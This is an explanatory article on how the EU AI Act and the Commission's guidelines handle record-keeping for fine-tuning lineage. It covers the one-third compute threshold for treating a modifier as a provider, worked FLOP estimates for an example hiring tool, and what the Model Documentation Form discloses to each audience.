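# Record-keeping requirements for fine-tuning lineage in AI regulation

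## What fine-tuning lineage is and why regulators ask for records of it

Developers often start from a model that has already been trained, called a base model, and train it further on additional data so that it can do something the base model did badly or not at all. This is fine-tuning. Other developers may then fine-tune the result, and the line of models that builds up is called fine-tuning lineage. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) defines lineage as the chain of parent-child dependencies between a model and the earlier models behind it, and treats it as one part of provenance, which covers a model's entire origin and history. A lineage record documents which model came from which, who made it, with what data, method and amount of computation, and in what order.

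Regulators ask for records of fine-tuning lineage because AI laws attach duties to particular companies and products, and fine-tuning makes it less clear which company and product a duty applies to. The main example of such a law is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. If one company trains a model and another retrains it, the authorities have to work out whether the first company is responsible for the result, the second is, or each is responsible for part of it. Regulators of medical devices, bank models and vehicles face a similar difficulty when a product changes after approval.

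### How one model is made from another

A language model consists of parameters, also called weights, and an architecture. The parameters are numbers, often billions of them, and the architecture determines the calculations that use them to turn an input into an output. Training gradually adjusts the parameters, using text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. Making a second model from the first nearly always means changing its parameters.

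In full fine-tuning, the developer continues training and lets every parameter change. This method can change the model the most, and it takes the most computation because the computer must calculate a correction for each of the billions of parameters. The training objective is a separate choice, so the word "fine-tuned" alone tells a reader little about what was done to a model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, lists several objectives: imitating labelled answers, earning rewards for good outputs (reinforcement learning), and predicting the next token in more text.

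Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheap alternative. The weights of one layer of the model form a matrix, W. Instead of changing W, the developer freezes it and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product serves as a correction:

W′ = W + sBA

where s is a scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. The developer can ship this small "adapter" as a separate file, for use alongside the base model, or add it into W and ship the sum. The sum has the same shape as the original matrix, so nobody can see from the layout of the file that an adapter went into it.

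In distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs, or sometimes the internal representations, of a stronger "teacher" model. The student need not contain any of the teacher's weights, so a record that tracks only the transfer of weight files would omit the teacher.

Merging combines the weights of several models into one. *Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026) describes *task arithmetic*, which takes a weighted average, as the simplest method. Merging can produce a new model from several parents with almost no training computation. Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision, for instance 4 bits each, so the model takes less memory and runs faster. It also uses little computation or data, but it usually reduces performance somewhat. Developers can also prune a model, removing parts of it, or make it "unlearn"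 particular information.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also list changes that do not alter the model's parameters. A company can store the same weights in another format, run them on different chips, write better prompts, connect the model to tools or sample its answers differently. Some of these changes make a product perform better on some tasks.

The order of steps matters because quantising a model to 4 bits can undo a small unlearning update, according to research that *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) discusses. Unlearning may change each weight only slightly, and rounding to a coarse grid can then give the changed weight the same value that the original would have rounded to. A record that lists unlearning and quantisation without their order therefore gives no assurance that the unlearned information is still gone.

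### Chains with several makers

A model can go through several of these steps in succession. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the declared relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. One family tree starts from an IBM Granite model with eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantised copies. Only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own, yet the tree ran to 147 models over five generations, many by developers with no connection to IBM. A merged model has more than one parent, so a lineage that includes merges is not strictly a tree.

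A commercial chain can be just as complex. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model named Composer 2. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies the base as Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor continued the pretraining on mostly code, first with short passages and then with long ones, and then did a short round of supervised training. It also built some extra layers from scratch, trained them against a checkpoint from the middle of that run, and joined them to the model for the last two phases. Cursor then used large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which updated all the parameters.

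The launch announcement did not mention this lineage. VentureBeat reported that an outside developer found the base model's identifier within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a proxy server. Cursor then confirmed it. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice-president put the base model's share of the total computation at about a quarter. That would mean Cursor used roughly three times as much computation as Moonshot had. The figure is Cursor's own, but legal responsibility can depend on such figures, and the public learned this one only because an outside developer investigated.

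### What a complete record contains

A simpler example can illustrate the rules. A company downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters the developer has published. The model has 70 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The company fine-tunes it on a dataset of 100 million tokens, in three passes over the data, and sells the result as a tool that ranks job applicants.

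| Part of the record | What belongs in it | The applicant-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Name, version and a digital fingerprint of the exact files | The 70-billion-parameter model, in the version downloaded |
| Earlier ancestry | The same facts for each model further back | 15 trillion training tokens, plus whatever else the developer disclosed |
| Maker | Who carried out each step, and for whom | The company |
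| Data | Sources, amount, number of passes | 100 million tokens, three passes |
| Method | Objective, algorithm, which parameters changed | Full fine-tuning and LoRA would both fit the facts |
| Computation | Operations used in each step, and how the company counted them | Not yet known; the company must measure or estimate it |
| Order | Sequence and dates, including any merging or quantisation | Training, then any quantisation before delivery |
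| Result | Fingerprint of the finished model | The version inside the tool |

The record needs to list the amount of text and the number of passes separately. Three passes over the same text take as much computation as one pass over three times as much text, but the training text is far less varied. The fingerprint identifies the exact file, since a name such as "version 2" can refer to different files in different months. The table omits test results because lineage covers where a model came from, not what it does. Those results belong in the provider's technical file.

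### Who reads it

The most immediate reader of these records is the next developer, who inherits the parent model's faults. Ajibode and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who build on such models. About 28 per cent of the publishers and 31 per cent of the users traced lineage further back than the immediate parent. Publishers did so mainly for provenance and reproducibility, and users out of concern for quality and reliability. Only a quarter of the users rated disclosure of the base model as critical when choosing a model, against almost half of the publishers. Only around 7 per cent of the invited publishers and 5 per cent of the invited users took part, so these percentages are rough. If the users' answers hold more widely, customer demand alone won't produce full records, which is some argument for a legal duty to keep them.

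An auditor checks the claims in the record against files, training logs and bills for computing time. Regulators want the record partly for their own use and partly for others to use. For general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, the AI Act has an annex for each purpose. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace-safety agency, lists Annex XI as covering technical documentation and Annex XII as covering information for "downstream" providers, who build the model into their own systems. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the Commission's AI Office can also order the operators of AI systems it supervises to retain data and documents, and operators can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers to its requests.

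A court is likely to be the last to use the record, after some harm has occurred, to find out whose step in the lineage caused it. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* accordingly treats the modification of general-purpose models as a matter of both liability and regulation.

### Why the law must decide whether a model is "the same"

In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or organisation that builds an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or commissions one, and then places it on the market under its own brand. The provider does not have to charge for it. "Placing on the market" means making the system or model available in the Union for the *first* time.

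The word "first" matters if the original developer has already released the 70-billion-parameter model in the EU. In that case, if the fine-tuned version counts as the same model, the company selling the ranking tool has not placed a model on the market and does not have a model provider's duties. If the same fine-tuned weights count as a new general-purpose model, the company has placed a model on the market and takes on those duties.

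The technology does not determine which reading is right. Pacchiardi and colleagues see "no objective and meaningful choice" of the point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one, and compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship once all its parts have been replaced. Recital 97 of the Act states that general-purpose models may be "fine-tuned into new models" but gives no threshold, so policymakers have to choose where to draw the line. For models, the Commission's indicative test is whether the change used more than one third of the computation used to train the original. For high-risk systems, the test under the Act is whether there has been a "substantial modification".

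If the threshold for treating a modifier as a provider is too low, a hobbyist who adjusts one of the Granite models becomes a regulated provider, and if it is too high, a model that behaves quite unlike its parent has no responsible provider who knows what changed. Recital 109 reduces the first problem by limiting a modifier's duties to the modification, for example to adding information on the changes and the new training data to the existing documentation. The resulting file is close to a lineage record, but it is only as good as the original documentation.

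### Model and system

The company in the example sells a tool that lets customers submit job applications and see them ranked. Under the Act, this tool is an AI system, which is legally separate from the model inside it, so a company can be the provider of a new system without being the provider of a new model. Ranking job applicants falls under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, for which the main duties start on 2 December 2027 under the European Union's amended timetable.

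The boundary between a model and a system is harder to define. The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" by itself. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed over 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They traced most official definitions to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose wording the EU largely followed. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of a system's environment. By 2024 it also described a model as the component that makes inferences, and its 2024 document used the term in several senses.

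Sun and colleagues propose a narrower test. A model is the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. A system is one or more models plus an interface and the configuration connecting the parts. A LoRA adapter is therefore part of the model, while a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every request), a database the model consults and the settings for sampling answers are not. Filters that screen inputs or outputs are a borderline case because some contain trained parameters of their own. The company's 100 million training tokens count as model data, and a file of current applicants that the tool looks up counts as system data.

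This is probably the most workable dividing line available, but sellers don't package their products according to it. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onwards, while Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers product-level safety filtering. Adapters are also difficult to place. An adapter can't run alone, so Sun and colleagues count it as part of the model it modifies. But if a developer publishes only the adapter, the combined model first exists on the computer of whoever joins the two files, and it is not obvious who has placed that model on the market. Sun and colleagues claim only to settle what counts as the model, not how much change makes it a new one.

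In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app running on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers argued that the capacity for sexual content lay in the model. The court looked at what they had built around it, including their changes to the system prompts and the configuration of the safety constraints. According to Sun and colleagues, the developers had not modified the model itself, so a lineage record of its weights would not have included the changes that counted against them.

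A lineage record may give little indication of how much fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour. Sun and colleagues note that shallow fine-tuning with very little computation can remove a model's safety guardrails, while far more extensive changes to the parameters may alter its behaviour less. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard amounts of data and computation as proxies for a change in behaviour, and think researchers still need to test how well they predict it. It is therefore unclear whether a regulator with only the applicant-ranking company's lineage record, even a complete and accurate one, could tell that a new accountable model or system exists.

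## Deciding whether a modified general-purpose model is a new one under EU law

The AI Act sets no threshold for when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one, so companies and regulators use the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission approved them in July 2025 and formally adopted them that November as document C(2025) 7719. Paragraph numbers differ between the two versions, so compliance files that cite a paragraph should also name the version.

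The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, and its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The July 2026 amendment's changes to the Act include later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited practices and clarifications of scope, according to the law firm Cooley. The amendment did not change the one-third test, because that test is in the guidelines and not in the Act.

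### A significant change, measured in computation

A downstream modifier is anyone who modifies a general-purpose model, other than its original provider or someone working on that provider's behalf. In the European Commission's view, the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only by making a "significant change" to how general or capable the model is, or to the systemic risk it carries. The Commission draws on its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

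Generality and risk are hard to measure, so the Commission adds an indicator that a company can calculate. The modifier is indicatively a provider if

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

*General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, treats significant change as the core test and the one-third compute threshold as a rule of thumb. The European Commission's *General FAQ* applies the threshold more strictly, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Suppose a company uses very little compute to strip the safety training from a highly capable model. It may have changed the model's systemic risk significantly enough to become a provider under the wording of the guidelines, but it would not be one under the wording of the FAQ.

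The Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model enough that authorities, and companies building on the model, need new documentation. The Commission also expects it to have used a lot of data, which the copyright policy and the public summary of training content cover. If the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission considers that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would alter that risk.

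The threshold is relative because training on a given amount of text takes more computation on a larger model. If the threshold were fixed, a company adapting a large model would reach it with far less text than a company adapting a small one, and the Commission wants to treat them equally.

Few modifications crossed the threshold when the Commission wrote the guidelines, and it describes the criterion as "primarily forward-looking". Cursor's Composer 2 suggests that this can change quickly. Cursor reports that training it used about three times as much computation as training the base model, or about nine times the threshold. The Commission counts code as text, so a coding model can fall within the rules. On these figures, Cursor would be the provider of the modified model once it offered the model in the EU.

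A company that becomes the provider of a new model by modifying an existing one has to document only its own modification if the base model carries no systemic risk. If the base model does carry systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The company must then assess and reduce that risk and notify the Commission within two weeks. The notification gives the amount of compute to two significant figures and describes how the company estimated it.

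### Estimating the computation

The annex to the guidelines describes two methods. One starts from the model. For large language models of the ordinary "dense" kind, in which every token passes through all the parameters,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed in training. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to run a token forwards through the model, and four to run the error backwards and work out the corrections. Repeated passes count each time. One of the Commission's examples is a model whose developer trained it on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, which the Commission enters as 10 trillion tokens.

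The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed actually used. A company can use either method, or another one, if it believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. It should also document its assumptions and the uncertainty. The margin matters mainly near the threshold. If a company reports that it used 30 per cent of the base model's compute, and both compute figures are within the permitted error, the true share could be anywhere from 16 to 56 per cent.

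What counts as training compute depends on the model's class. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts the computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". It uses a broader cumulative figure to determine whether a model has systemic risk, and for models that already do. This figure includes the compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data, even discarded samples, and the earlier training of any models whose weights the developer merged or used as a starting point. The developer can leave out evaluations, safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of reward models and of teacher models used in distillation.

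Reinforcement learning is difficult to fit into the narrower definition. The model generates many answers, another program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to update the parameters. The guidelines do not specify whether generating the answers "directly" contributes to the updates. Including or excluding the compute used to generate answers could change the total considerably for a run like Cursor's, which ended with large-scale reinforcement learning. Recording the compute for each activity separately is therefore safer, because a single total cannot be recalculated under another definition.

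### The applicant-ranking tool

The company in the running example started from a model with 70 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is below 10²⁵, so the Act does not presume systemic risk. A third of it is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company made three passes over 100 million tokens, so its own run used

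6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁶) = 1.26 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The run would need about 17,000 times as much compute to make the company a model provider. At the chip speed in one of the Commission's examples (half of a peak of 989 trillion operations a second), the run takes about 71 chip-hours, and reaching the threshold would take about 1.2 million.

If the company used LoRA, it would skip the corrections for the frozen weights. This would save only about a third of the arithmetic, because every token still passes forward and backward through the whole model. Using LoRA therefore hardly affects the legal answer here.

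The parameter count appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so for ordinary fine-tuning the one-third test is whether the modifier processed more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. In this case that would take more than 5 trillion tokens. The calculation doesn't depend on the content of the text, so a dataset of biased hiring decisions gives the same result as an equally large dataset of cookery books.

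### When nobody knows the base model's compute

If the company makes a much larger run, a single pass over 200 billion tokens, it uses 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, about 4 per cent of the threshold, and is still not a model provider. That conclusion depends on knowing how much text the developer used to train the base model. If the developer never published the figure, and the modifier can neither be expected to know it nor estimate it, the European Commission replaces the threshold with a fixed one, which is a third of 10²³ FLOP for a general-purpose model without systemic risk and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk.

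| What the company knows about the base model | Threshold (FLOP) | The run of 8.4 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | Below: not a provider |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 2.5 times above: a provider |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below: not a provider |

The first two rows differ only in the upstream record, which changes the legal answer even though the weights and the training run are the same. The modifier also has to know which class the base model belongs to, since the two fixed thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred.

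For any base model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a third of 10²³ is lower than the true threshold. Not knowing the base model's training compute can therefore only make the rule stricter for people who modify ordinary general-purpose models. This gives modifiers a reason to ask for the figure, but gives the original developer no reason to provide it.

The developer may also be acting lawfully by not sharing its compute figure. The FAQ lists computational resources in the documentation for authorities, but not in the documentation for companies that build on the model. Developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk can be exempt from providing either. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Clifford Chance (2025), another law firm, reads the guidelines as applying to anyone who significantly changes such an older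 model after 2 August 2025. A modifier could therefore need the compute figure two years before the developer has to document it.

The company with the 200-billion-token run probably needs only good grounds for thinking that the base model was trained on more than 600 billion tokens, three times its own amount, rather than an exact figure. The models of 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters for which the Commission estimates compute with the formula were trained on between 3.3 and 36 trillion tokens, so a useful 70-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to have been trained on less than 600 billion. I expect the Commission would accept this argument, but the guidelines do not discuss lower bounds, and the 30 per cent margin applies to estimates. The company should write the argument down before release.

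### The original developer's own changes

The one-third test does not apply when the original provider retrains its own model. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and to include everything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, before or after release. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model trained it further using another 50% of the original compute, the result would legally be the same model, but an outside company that did the same work independently would become the provider of a modified model.

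Under the Commission's preliminary guidelines, a provider's own modification would have created a distinct model if it used more than roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third of the threshold then proposed for general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The 200-billion-token run would have used more than twenty times that much compute, so its developer would have needed a new set of documents for what it probably regarded as a routine update. In the final version, the threshold applies only to downstream actors, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

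The asymmetry makes sense if the purpose is to find a responsible party. The original provider is already responsible for the model and must keep its documentation up to date throughout the lifecycle. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing that risk. Treating the provider's modified version as a new model would add paperwork without adding another responsible party.

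A drawback of treating a model as the same one throughout its lifecycle is that a developer can retrain a 2024 model heavily in 2026 and keep the extended compliance deadline of August 2027. Hacker and Holweg also argue that a company's own successor model may be new if it behaves differently in kind on standard evaluations, for example in how it reasons or in its risks. They treat a change of version number as some indication of this.

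### Chains, interfaces, distillation and merging

The ratio works best when one outside company modifies a model once. If three companies modify a model in turn, each using 30 per cent of the original compute, none of them crosses the threshold, even though together they have used 90 per cent and the final model may have little in common with the first. The guidelines do not specify whether the second company should compare its run with the first developer's model or with the version it received. If it uses the version it received, its threshold rises to 43 per cent of the original compute, and the threshold rises again with each later modification.

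The April 2025 draft dealt with part of this problem. According to Hacker and Holweg, a modifier would also have become a provider if its run took the combined compute past 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. They approved because the rule would have stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by dividing development among several firms. The final guidelines have no such rule. A company that adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ takes the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the added compute is only 22 per cent of the original, which is below the one-third threshold.

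Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not specify whether to add together repeated changes by one company, and advises companies to keep a running total. If the applicant-ranking company made its 200-billion-token run every month, the total would pass the threshold in the 26th month, though no single entry in its record would show this.

Orrick also finds a gap below the threshold, because neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that a smaller modification complies. By implication it is the original provider, who may not know about the modification. Orrick notes an exception for a licensee that puts the modified model on the market under its own name. Hacker and Holweg likewise think that branding a general-purpose model as its own should make a company the provider, however much compute the modification used. To address the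 gap, Orrick recommends contracts that require the modifier to report its changes and allow the provider to audit them. Developers of open-source models have less room to do this, since a licence that restricts modification too far loses the open-source exemption.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's interface, it can be unclear who the modifier is. The customer uploads examples and pays for the run, while the provider does the training and keeps the weights. The Commission would decide case by case, and considers control over the weights an important factor. If the provider is the modifier, the change is part of the original model's lifecycle. If the customer is the modifier, it usually cannot do the calculation, because it doesn't know the parameter count or the base model's compute. The customer can record the data, the number of passes and the dates, but only the provider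 can supply the rest.

Distillation doesn't fit the ratio, because the student's weights may be entirely new. If another company trains the student, the natural question is whether the student is itself a general-purpose model. The Commission's indicator is more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A student with 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, would use about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP and fall short, and the teacher's training need not count toward the total. The guidelines allow an exception for a model below that figure if it can still perform a wide range of tasks. Hacker and Holweg would presume that a student is general-purpose if its teacher is above the threshold. They think distillation generally produces a new model, especially when a different company does it.

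On a literal reading, the ratio for a merged model is close to zero. For assessing systemic risk, however, the annex requires the developer to include the compute that went into all the combined weights. Suppose someone merges two models of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. If their developers trained them separately, the total is 1.26 × 10²⁵ and the Act presumes systemic risk. If both are light fine-tunes of the same 70-billion-parameter base, the sensible reading is to count the shared training once, which leaves the total well below 10²⁵. Nobody can tell which total is right without a record of the models' ancestry. Even with that record, the guidelines do not settle whether the person who merged the models is the provider of the result.

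### Adding an assessment of risk

Hacker and Holweg, responding to the April 2025 draft, accept the one-third figure as a baseline but not as the only criterion. Under their "compute and consequence scanning" test, the company compares its compute with the original model's, as the Commission proposes, and also carries out a consequence scan whatever the result. The scan borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. The company is a provider if its compute exceeds the threshold or if the scan reveals a major risk from the modification, even one made with very little compute, unless the company has extensive evidence to the contrary.

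They sort the common kinds of modification accordingly:

| Modification | One-third test | Hacker and Holweg's classification |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt, or a document store the model consults | No training, so no effect | Insubstantial, unless the scan finds a major risk |
| Small fine-tune on ordinary industrial data | Below | Insubstantial |
| Small fine-tune on biased or hateful data | Below | Substantial |
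| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | Depends on the size of the run | Generally substantial |
| Disabling safeguards by changing the weights | Usually below | Substantial |
| Distillation | Does not fit | New model |

A strong argument against counting only compute concerns a company that uses little compute to fine-tune a systemic-risk model on hate speech and releases it as a chatbot. Under a compute-only test, the company is not a provider. The original developer did not make the change, and a chatbot is not a high-risk system under the Act, so nobody has to assess the new risks. Small fine-tunes have changed a model's behaviour widely in experiments, so the worry is more than theoretical.

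The Commission's case for the compute threshold is mostly practical. It wanted conditions that many small companies could check cheaply, and a spokesperson quoted by The Stack described the compute criterion for general-purpose models as fairly straightforward. Two people with the same training logs should calculate roughly the same ratio. A consequence scan depends on the judgement of a company that has an incentive not to find a major risk, because finding one would give it new duties.

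Hacker and Holweg's examples show how difficult the judgement is. In one, a model answers maintenance questions from outdated manuals, which could get a worker killed. They would not treat its operator as a model provider, because the fault lies in the system around the model and tort law deals with it. They would treat the operator as a provider if the risks were truly catastrophic, as with a similar tool in a nuclear power plant. The distinction is defensible, but two companies would probably not apply it the same way.

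The hybrid test would also cover many more companies, because it generally treats reinforcement learning from feedback as substantial. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers the same trade-off more generally. Duties on downstream developers can fall disproportionately on small firms, so ideally they would cover only the developers likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. Consequence scanning is meant to identify those developers, whereas a compute ratio identifies the ones with the largest training runs. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, expects compute to become a poorer proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve.

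The choice of test makes little difference for the applicant-ranking tool. If the company's 100 million tokens contain biased hiring decisions, Hacker and Holweg's hybrid test would make the company a model provider, but it will have the heavier duties for high-risk systems anyway. The hybrid test matters most for products outside the high-risk list, such as the hate-speech chatbot, because model duties may be the only ones that apply to them.

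The compute threshold seems adequate for deciding who must document a modification, since a larger training run usually means more new data to describe. It is a much weaker test for the systemic-risk duties, which concern what the model can do. The Commission could already act against a small but dangerous modification by relying on "significant change" in systemic risk, provided it does not treat the wording of its FAQ as a limit.

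Hacker and Holweg also suggest two tracks in place of the choice between full provider duties and none. Companies making substantial modifications would evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change. Companies making minor ones would skip pre-market testing but carry out and document an internal consequence analysis. The second track may be the more useful part, because it would create records of the many modifications below the one-third threshold, which modifiers currently have no model-level duty to document.

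## What must be on file for a modified general-purpose model in the EU

A company that counts as the provider of a general-purpose model must keep a file on that model. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* divides the file into four parts. Point (a) is technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results, which the provider gives to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Point (b) is information for "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. Point (c) is a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Point (d) is a public summary of the training content that follows an AI Office template.

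Two annexes set the minimum content of the first two parts. The European Commission's *Annex XII*, for downstream providers, covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, licence, architecture, number of parameters, and input and output formats. It also covers the technical means of building the model into a product, and the type, provenance and curation of the training data. Annex XI, for the authorities, starts with much the same description and adds the design of the training process and, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes, the computation used, the training time and the energy consumed. Its items apply "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model" (Future of Life Institute, *Annex XI*). The second part of Annex XI applies only to models with systemic risk.

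Neither Annex XI nor Annex XII has an item for the name of the base model. A provider could mention it when describing the training process to the authorities under Annex XI, but Annex XII has no comparable place for it. The field for naming the base model comes from a voluntary code.

### The Model Documentation Form

Signatories to the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to documenting all the information listed in a standard form, though they can use another layout. A provider that neither signs the Code nor follows a European harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

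The form has a field called "Model dependencies". If the provider made its model by modifying or fine-tuning one or more general-purpose models already on the market, it lists their names, and their versions where there are several. Otherwise it writes "N/A". The AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers can all see the answer. Most other facts in a lineage record have a smaller audience, as the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* shows when its fields are set against the 70-billion-parameter model in the running example:

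| Part of the lineage record | AI Office sees | National authorities see | Downstream providers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Names and versions, or "N/A" | The same | The same |
| Earlier ancestry | No separate field | No separate field | No separate field |
| Maker | Legal name | Legal name | Legal name |
| Type and provenance of data | Ticked categories | Ticked categories | Ticked categories |
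| Amount of data | 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens | 2 × 10¹³ tokens | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | 7.0 × 10¹⁰ | 50 to 100 billion | 50 to 100 billion |
| Method and order of training | Description of about 400 words | The same | Nothing |
| Computation | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nothing |
| Fingerprint of the result | Hash or web address, where available | The same | Nothing |

Downstream providers receive their items without having to ask, but authorities must submit a request that states its legal basis and purpose, and they receive only the items strictly necessary for their task. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, typically when checking a high-risk system built on another company's model. All recipients must protect trade secrets.

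Because of the rounding, a national authority that sees only "10²⁴" cannot tell whether the base model used 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP or nine times that, so it cannot use the figure to apply the one-third test. It would have to leave the test to the AI Office, which has the more exact number.

A modifier who is also a downstream provider may be able to get the base model's compute figure by asking. Signatories of the Code promise to answer requests for further information, normally within 14 days, if a downstream provider needs it to understand the model or to comply with the Act. A company that can't tell whether it has become a model provider arguably needs the figure to comply. But the promise is subject to trade secrets, so a developer that regards its compute as one will probably refuse.

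The dependencies field covers only general-purpose models already on the market, so an unreleased internal checkpoint would not appear. It is also unclear whether a distilled "student" model counts as a modification of its teacher. If the student learned from text that the teacher generated, the provider has to describe the teacher elsewhere, as a model used to make synthetic data, but downstream providers can't see that description. The field has no place for the parent's fingerprint, and it is not clear whether "one or more" models includes grandparents. A reader may therefore have to trace the ancestry from one company's file to the next, which works only if every company along the way keeps one.

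### Updating the file and keeping old versions

Signatories complete the documentation when they place the model on the market and update it when relevant information changes, including when they release a new version of the same model. Each edition of the form has a date and a version number. Signatories also commit to checking the documentation's quality, protecting it from unintended changes and keeping it as evidence.

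They keep superseded editions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market, regardless of when each edition was written. Article 53 itself sets no retention period. The Commission treats a provider's own retrained versions as the same model, so a developer that releases a model in September 2026 and retrains it heavily in 2035 can discard the documentation of the 2026 version in September 2036, about a year after replacing it. Another company may still be selling a fine-tune of the 2026 version then. A modifier that wants a longer record of its model's ancestry should save its own copy of whatever the original developer discloses.

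### Three kinds of file

If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model trains it further, using an additional 50% of the original training compute, it issues a new edition of the file that includes the new data and training stage and a compute figure of about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It keeps applying its copyright policy, and the AI Office's template determines when it has to update the public summary. The dependencies field probably stays at "N/A", since the retrained version isn't legally a new model. Lineage within a developer's own model family therefore appears mainly in the list of version names and in the differences between successive editions of the file.

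A company that modifies another company's model and exceeds the one-third threshold has to cover only the modification in each part of its file. The European Commission expects the technical documentation and the information for downstream providers to cover what changed, and the copyright policy and public summary to cover the data used in the change. The Code contains the same limit. A company based outside the EU also has to appoint a representative in the Union.

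Cursor's Composer 2, for example, is well above the threshold. If Cursor offered the model in the EU and followed the Code, its file would list Kimi K2.5 as a dependency, describe Cursor's own training stages and give the compute used for them. The file would not have to cover the data Moonshot used to train the base model. The outside developer who identified that base model would not have seen the form, because signatories only have to *consider* making it public.

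The modifier's file can be understood only alongside the original developer's. The modifier can't supply the developer's file, because it normally receives only what Annex XII entitles downstream providers to see. Only the AI Office can request both files and combine them. Even then, the two compute figures may not be comparable, because the Commission has not yet used its power to prescribe a common method of measuring compute and each provider describes its own.

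Article 53 includes evaluation results in the technical documentation, but the guidelines do not specify whether a modifier has to repeat the original tests on the modified model. The original results come from different weights, so a careful modifier would repeat at least the tests whose results its training could have changed, and state which of the original results it is reusing.

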